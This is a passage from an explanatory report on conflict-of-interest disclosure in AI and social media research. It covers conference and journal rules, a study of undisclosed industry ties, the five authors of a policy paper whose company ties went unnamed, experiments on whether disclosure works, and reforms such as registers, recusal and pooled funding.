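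The conferences are stricter about who reviews a paper. NeurIPS bars anyone who has worked for an author's institution in the past three years from reviewing that author's work, along with the author's relatives, doctoral supervisors and recent co-authors. The rule doesn't cover grants, so a professor whose laboratory depends on Google's money, but who has never worked there or written a paper with its staff, could review a paper by Google's researchers unless she chose to declare the conflict.

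None of these rules applies to preprints, which are papers posted online before review. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints under their own names, but requires the funding statement only in the final paper. Journalists and officials can therefore read a striking result about AI safety months before its authors have to disclose who funded it.

### Journals and medicine

Leading science journals also require authors to declare competing interests, going back three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). A researcher who left Meta four and a half years ago would have to declare that job in *Science* but not in the other two.

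Medical journals have gone further towards a common standard. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors that lists possible ties for authors to check, including grants, consulting fees, patents, shares and gifts. The form covers the previous three years, except for support for the work itself, which has no time limit. A list like this reminds authors of ties they might not think of as conflicts, and might leave out if asked only a general question about competing interests.

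The United States also has a public register, Open Payments, to which drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors. Because the companies do the reporting, the register doesn't depend on doctors remembering their payments. No equivalent exists for payments from AI companies to the researchers who study them.

The register makes omissions easier to find, but does not prevent them. MDedge (2024) describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by the oncologist Aaron Mitchell, of doctors who endorsed drugs and devices on X in 2022. Nearly one in three did not disclose payments from the manufacturers, even though anyone could look those payments up. Posts on X are less formal than journal articles, so doctors may take disclosure less seriously there.

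### How often researchers leave out their ties

The best measurement of compliance with disclosure rules in technology research covers papers on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and two co-authors collected 295 such papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to see whether any of the 1,210 authors had worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the journal's disclosure period.

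They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of all the papers mentioned a company tie anywhere, including in the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. The 29-point gap is the "nearly one-third" in the title of the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

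This does not mean that nearly a third of the papers broke the rules. The most common tie was a past collaboration, which could be a single paper written with a Microsoft employee on another subject. Many researchers would not consider that a competing interest, and some editors might agree. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call these ties "disclosable" to distinguish them from competing interests. Bak-Coleman has asked journals to audit the social media research they published and to correct the record where authors broke a journal's rules.

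However, the search missed many payments. The team could compare public records with CVs for the journals' academic editors, and only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public records. If the same is true for authors, public records reveal about one funded year in seven. The true share of papers with ties isn't necessarily seven times higher, because many of the missing payments probably went to people already known to have received other payments.

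Editors and reviewers had ties too. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it. Of 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% had recent ties. They may have told the editors privately.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues combine these figures to estimate that 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. They start with 194 papers whose authors or editors had known ties. If each of the other 101 papers had two reviewers, and each reviewer had a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one did is

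1 − 0.7² = 51%.

That adds about 52 papers, for a total of 246 out of 295, or 83%. This is slightly higher than the published 80%, but within its margin of error. Both figures depend on the assumption that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named. In both, a paper also counts as tied to industry if one of its reviewers once wrote a different paper with someone at Google, which is weak evidence that the companies influenced the paper under review.

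Even people who study disclosure do not always list the same ties in each paper. In their 2026 paper, Bak-Coleman and three colleagues report that Google and Meta paid for two of them to stay at conferences, that one had been senior personnel on a Meta grant in 2018 without receiving money from it, and that a research centre to which two of them belonged had received funding and computing credits from Microsoft. In their paper on industry influence, published three months earlier, the same four complain about poor disclosure but declare only Bak-Coleman's consulting for the United Nations. Some of the omitted ties were old or minor, and preprints are not subject to a journal's rules, but readers of the earlier paper would not have learned of the Microsoft funding.

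There seems to be no comparable study of AI research. The counts described earlier show how many AI researchers have company ties or thank company funders, but not how many left out a tie they should have declared. NeurIPS's rule would make such a study fairly easy. Someone could compare the disclosure statements in a random sample of accepted papers with the authors' CVs, company announcements of grants and donors' lists. Ideally, they would contact the authors before calling anything a breach, since some apparent omissions will be mistakes in the records.

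### Five authors of a policy paper

The clearest example in AI is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), a policy article with seventeen authors. It argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before committing to major new rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president for AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect, including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks.

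In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had affiliations besides the universities listed, and that the article gave only their personal views. It still did not name the companies. The note is the only response that Casper and colleagues report. It makes clear that the authors were not speaking for their companies, but a legislator would also need the companies' names to judge whether the authors could lose money if regulation passed.

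These were prominent people whose company roles were hardly secret. A specialist would have recognised most of them, though a legislator's assistant might not. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive they do not demonstrate. The article also supported measures that a company trying to avoid scrutiny might dislike, such as incident reporting and testing models for weaknesses. One article cannot show how common such omissions are, but it does show that conference and journal rules offer little protection when researchers publish elsewhere. A policy institute could close this gap for its own reports by asking authors to complete the medical journals' form, with free computing power and model access added to the list.

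### Does disclosure make advice better?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment in which disclosing a conflict of interest left people more misled by biased advice, although disclosure is meant to help them correct for it. Participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of the jars. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, and others if they were high. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested higher values, and they exaggerated even more when this incentive was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough.

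An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An adviser thinks a jar holds $20 and recommends an estimate of $24 when his incentive is secret. When he has to disclose it, he recommends $28, perhaps because he expects people to discount his advice or feels he has given them fair warning. If the listener takes off $2, her estimate is $26. She would have been closer to the truth, at $24, if she had not known about the incentive and had believed him.

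Researchers have less freedom to exaggerate than these advisers did, because a paper contains data and must satisfy co-authors and reviewers. The experiment is most relevant when a researcher gives an opinion that nobody can easily check, such as the probability of a catastrophe or the likely effect of a law.

*Nothing to Declare* (2014), a later paper by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, was more encouraging. It found that having to disclose conflicts of interest led advisers to avoid them when they could. Researchers who need a company's unreleased model can't avoid the conflict, but a professor can usually turn down a consulting fee, and might do so if she had to mention it in every paper.

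It is less clear that disclosure would change reviewers' decisions. In 2019 Leslie John, Loewenstein and two colleagues reported a randomised trial at a medical journal in which reviewers who received the authors' disclosures rated papers much the same as reviewers who did not. If reviewers of AI papers behave similarly, NeurIPS loses little by not telling them who funded a paper until it is accepted. Readers might still use the information, for instance by waiting for an independent study before relying on a result.

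### A sample statement

A hypothetical AI safety researcher who has tested a new way of catching sabotage by an AI model could disclose all her ties in the following statement.

> The Harbour Foundation supported this work with a $200,000 grant. The foundation's main donor owns shares in Company A, which makes the model tested here. Company A gave the author access to the model before its release and $30,000 of free use. It could have withdrawn this access at any time. It read the paper before submission but had no right to change it. The author left Company A four and a half years ago and kept no shares. Her husband owns about $400,000 of the company's stock. She has applied to the Harbour Foundation for another grant.

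Under most of the existing rules, she could publish much less than this.

| Rule | Foundation grant | Free model access | Past job | Husband's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Covered | Covered | Too old | Not covered, since authors list only their own ties |
| ICML | Covered | Covered | Left to her judgement | Left to her judgement |
| FAccT | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
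| Medical journals' form | Covered | Covered | Too old | Left to her judgement |

Her past job falls within the five-year limit at *Science*, but not within the limits at *Nature* or *PNAS*. A public register modelled on Open Payments would record some of the interests that the conferences miss. Open Payments covers stakes in drug and device companies held by doctors' close relatives, so a similar register for AI could include her husband's shares. But Open Payments excludes publicly traded shares, so his would disappear from the register if Company A went public. The register would also omit the foundation's grant, because only companies report to Open Payments.

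The biggest gap concerns the foundation, because no rule in the table specifically requires her to find out where its money comes from. Under NeurIPS's rule, she would write "Grant from the Harbour Foundation", which most readers would take as a sign of independence from the company. No rule specifically covers her application for another grant either, though it may matter more to her than the one she has already spent.

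A statement this full could also reveal finances her husband wants to keep private, and it could lead readers to dismiss a sound result because the list looks bad. Giving ranges instead of exact sums would protect some of his privacy. Stating what control each funder had over the research would also help, because a funder who can block publication is a greater danger than one who paid for a flight.

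### Changing what counts as a tie

The simplest reform is to widen the definition of a tie to include, for example, relatives' shares, free access to models and any right a funder has to review results. This would help most with the influence companies exert through data and access.

The terms of a grant can matter more than its size. Academe's *Protecting Academic Freedom with Transparent Funding* (2022) describes agreements between American universities and the foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who supports free-market causes. At Florida State University, agreements from 2008 and 2013 let an advisory board appointed by the donor withhold money. Funding for one teaching post depended on a yearly judgement that its holder was advancing the programme's aims. A professor there who only named the foundation in her papers would not have told readers about these terms. The article's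 lead author works for a group that campaigns against Koch's influence, but the article quotes the agreements directly.

Universities can publish their agreements with donors and give their academics a say in them. In 2022 professors at Brown University voted two to one to postpone a centre funded by Koch's foundation, then narrowly approved it a few months later, after the university strengthened its rules on donations. Donors to AI safety research could publish their grant agreements too, which would show whether the donors reserve any power over results.

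It is harder to decide whether researchers should disclose dependence on a company's methods. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (*PNAS*, 2025), González-Bailón and Lazer rejected a claim that recent social media studies had given companies control over how variables were coded, though they agreed that companies have too much power over data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that academics who rely on a platform's own categories should disclose this, because reviewers cannot otherwise assess the work properly. The same issue will arise when academics use an AI company's system to label conversations as harmful or harmless. Naming the classifier in the methods section would be enough, whether or not anyone considers relying on it a conflict of interest.

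### Registers, audits and penalties

A public register would make researchers' statements easier to check. The philanthropic donors whom critics accuse of steering AI safety are often easier to trace than the companies, because Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish many of their grants, while companies publish less about theirs. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since some recipients publish many papers and others none, but they suggest that much of the money goes unmentioned in papers. Meta's list also omits its informal grants.

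Bak-Coleman and his co-authors recommend a conflict-of-interest database shared by many journals, so that authors who report a tie once do not forget it later. They also want journals to remind authors several times, audit old papers and treat omissions like other breaches of publication ethics, with penalties that could include mandatory retraction. Retraction seems too harsh for most cases. A paper whose author forgot a travel grant may be accurate, and retracting it would deprive readers of a true result. A prominent correction would be enough for honest mistakes, with retraction reserved for authors who deliberately concealed a tie that made the findings unreliable.

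Registers could also help researchers study influence. In the social media papers, company ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how platforms operate. This pattern could arise because companies prefer research that blames users rather than their products, or because people who study misinformation need more company data. With full records of who received money and when, researchers could check whether scientists changed subjects after a grant or were already studying those subjects before it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not do this with the records they had.

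### Recusal and divestment

Recusal, in which people with a conflict of interest step aside from a decision, could reduce the influence of researchers with company ties over which papers are published and which grants are funded. NeurIPS already applies it to colleagues and co-authors, and could extend it to major funders. Finding enough qualified people would be difficult, however, because excluding everyone with a company tie would remove many of the most experienced reviewers. Among authors with six or more papers in the social media study, nearly all had such ties.

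A milder rule would require each paper to have at least one reviewer without a relevant tie. If 30% of reviewers have ties and a conference assigns three to each paper at random, all three will have ties on only about 3% of papers (0.3³), so the rule would affect few of them. If 60% had ties, it would affect about 22%, which is still manageable. The organisers could apply the rule themselves without revealing the authors' names to reviewers.

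Divestment, or selling the shares that create a conflict, would do more for third-party evaluators and their funders. If Good Ventures sold its Anthropic shares, for example, its grantees would no longer have the interest in Anthropic's success that Kevin Bass complained of. An individual may be unable to sell shares while a company is private, so stepping aside is the practical alternative. Divestment also wouldn't prevent a donor from funding only research he agrees with.

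### Pooled funding and protected access

Pooled funding, as in the Alignment Project, goes further because the donors do not choose the recipients, so a researcher could criticise one donor without risking all her support. This is the main remedy for the fears Cremer and Kemp described, provided the donors cannot punish the fund by leaving together. It has less influence on which subjects researchers study, because donors can still decide which funds to join. It also fails if the people choosing recipients reward output that company money made possible, as Holman and Bruner's simulation showed.

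Government money would give researchers another alternative, but it is scarce in this area. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the $43.8 billion Meta spent on research and development in 2024 with the $267 million the US government spent on grants to study misinformation over the four years of the Biden administration. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of Meta's spending presumably went on building products. But if just 1% of it went to studying effects on people, that would be $438 million in one year, more than the four-year total for the government grants.

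None of these reforms helps researchers who cannot get the data. Governments would have to give outside researchers a legal right of access, as the European Union has begun to do for large online platforms under its Digital Services Act. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest having an independent board decide who gets access to sensitive data, and having researchers analyse it in secure facilities like those used for US census records. They also propose requiring companies to release internal research after a set period, or at least to reveal which experiments they have run.

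In AI, such rules would address companies' control over publication and data, which disclosure does little about. If OpenAI decided not to publish a study of job losses, there would be no paper in which to declare a conflict of interest. A rule that forced companies to publish everything might discourage them from studying harms at all, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. Requiring companies only to list their studies would reduce that risk, and outsiders would still know what to ask about.

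### What a statement cannot reveal about selection

Suppose two researchers each publish a paper on human extinction and correctly disclose funding from the same foundation. One had worried about AI for ten years before she applied for the grant. The other took up the subject because money was available. Their disclosures are identical, although the first case suggests that the foundation selected someone already interested in the subject, and the second suggests that money changed what someone studied. A third researcher, whose application the foundation rejected because it disliked her approach, may never write a paper, so no disclosure would reflect the rejection.

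Disclosure also becomes less informative as ties become more common. If almost every senior researcher in a field has taken money from the same few sources, one researcher's disclosure gives readers little reason to trust her less than her colleagues. Readers would need to know how the field might differ with other funders, which no individual author can tell them.

FAccT comes closest to asking about beliefs by letting authors include a "positionality statement" on how their background and experience shaped the work. A longtermist could use one to explain why she studies extinction, or a critic of longtermism to explain why he studies discrimination. Requiring these statements would be a mistake because reviewers and employers could use them to punish unpopular views, and readers would still not learn what a funder was looking for.

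Funders hold the missing evidence in their application files. Donors and companies could let independent researchers see both rejected and successful applications, in confidence and with names removed. If proposals of similar quality succeeded more often when the applicant already shared the funder's views, that would be direct evidence of selection.
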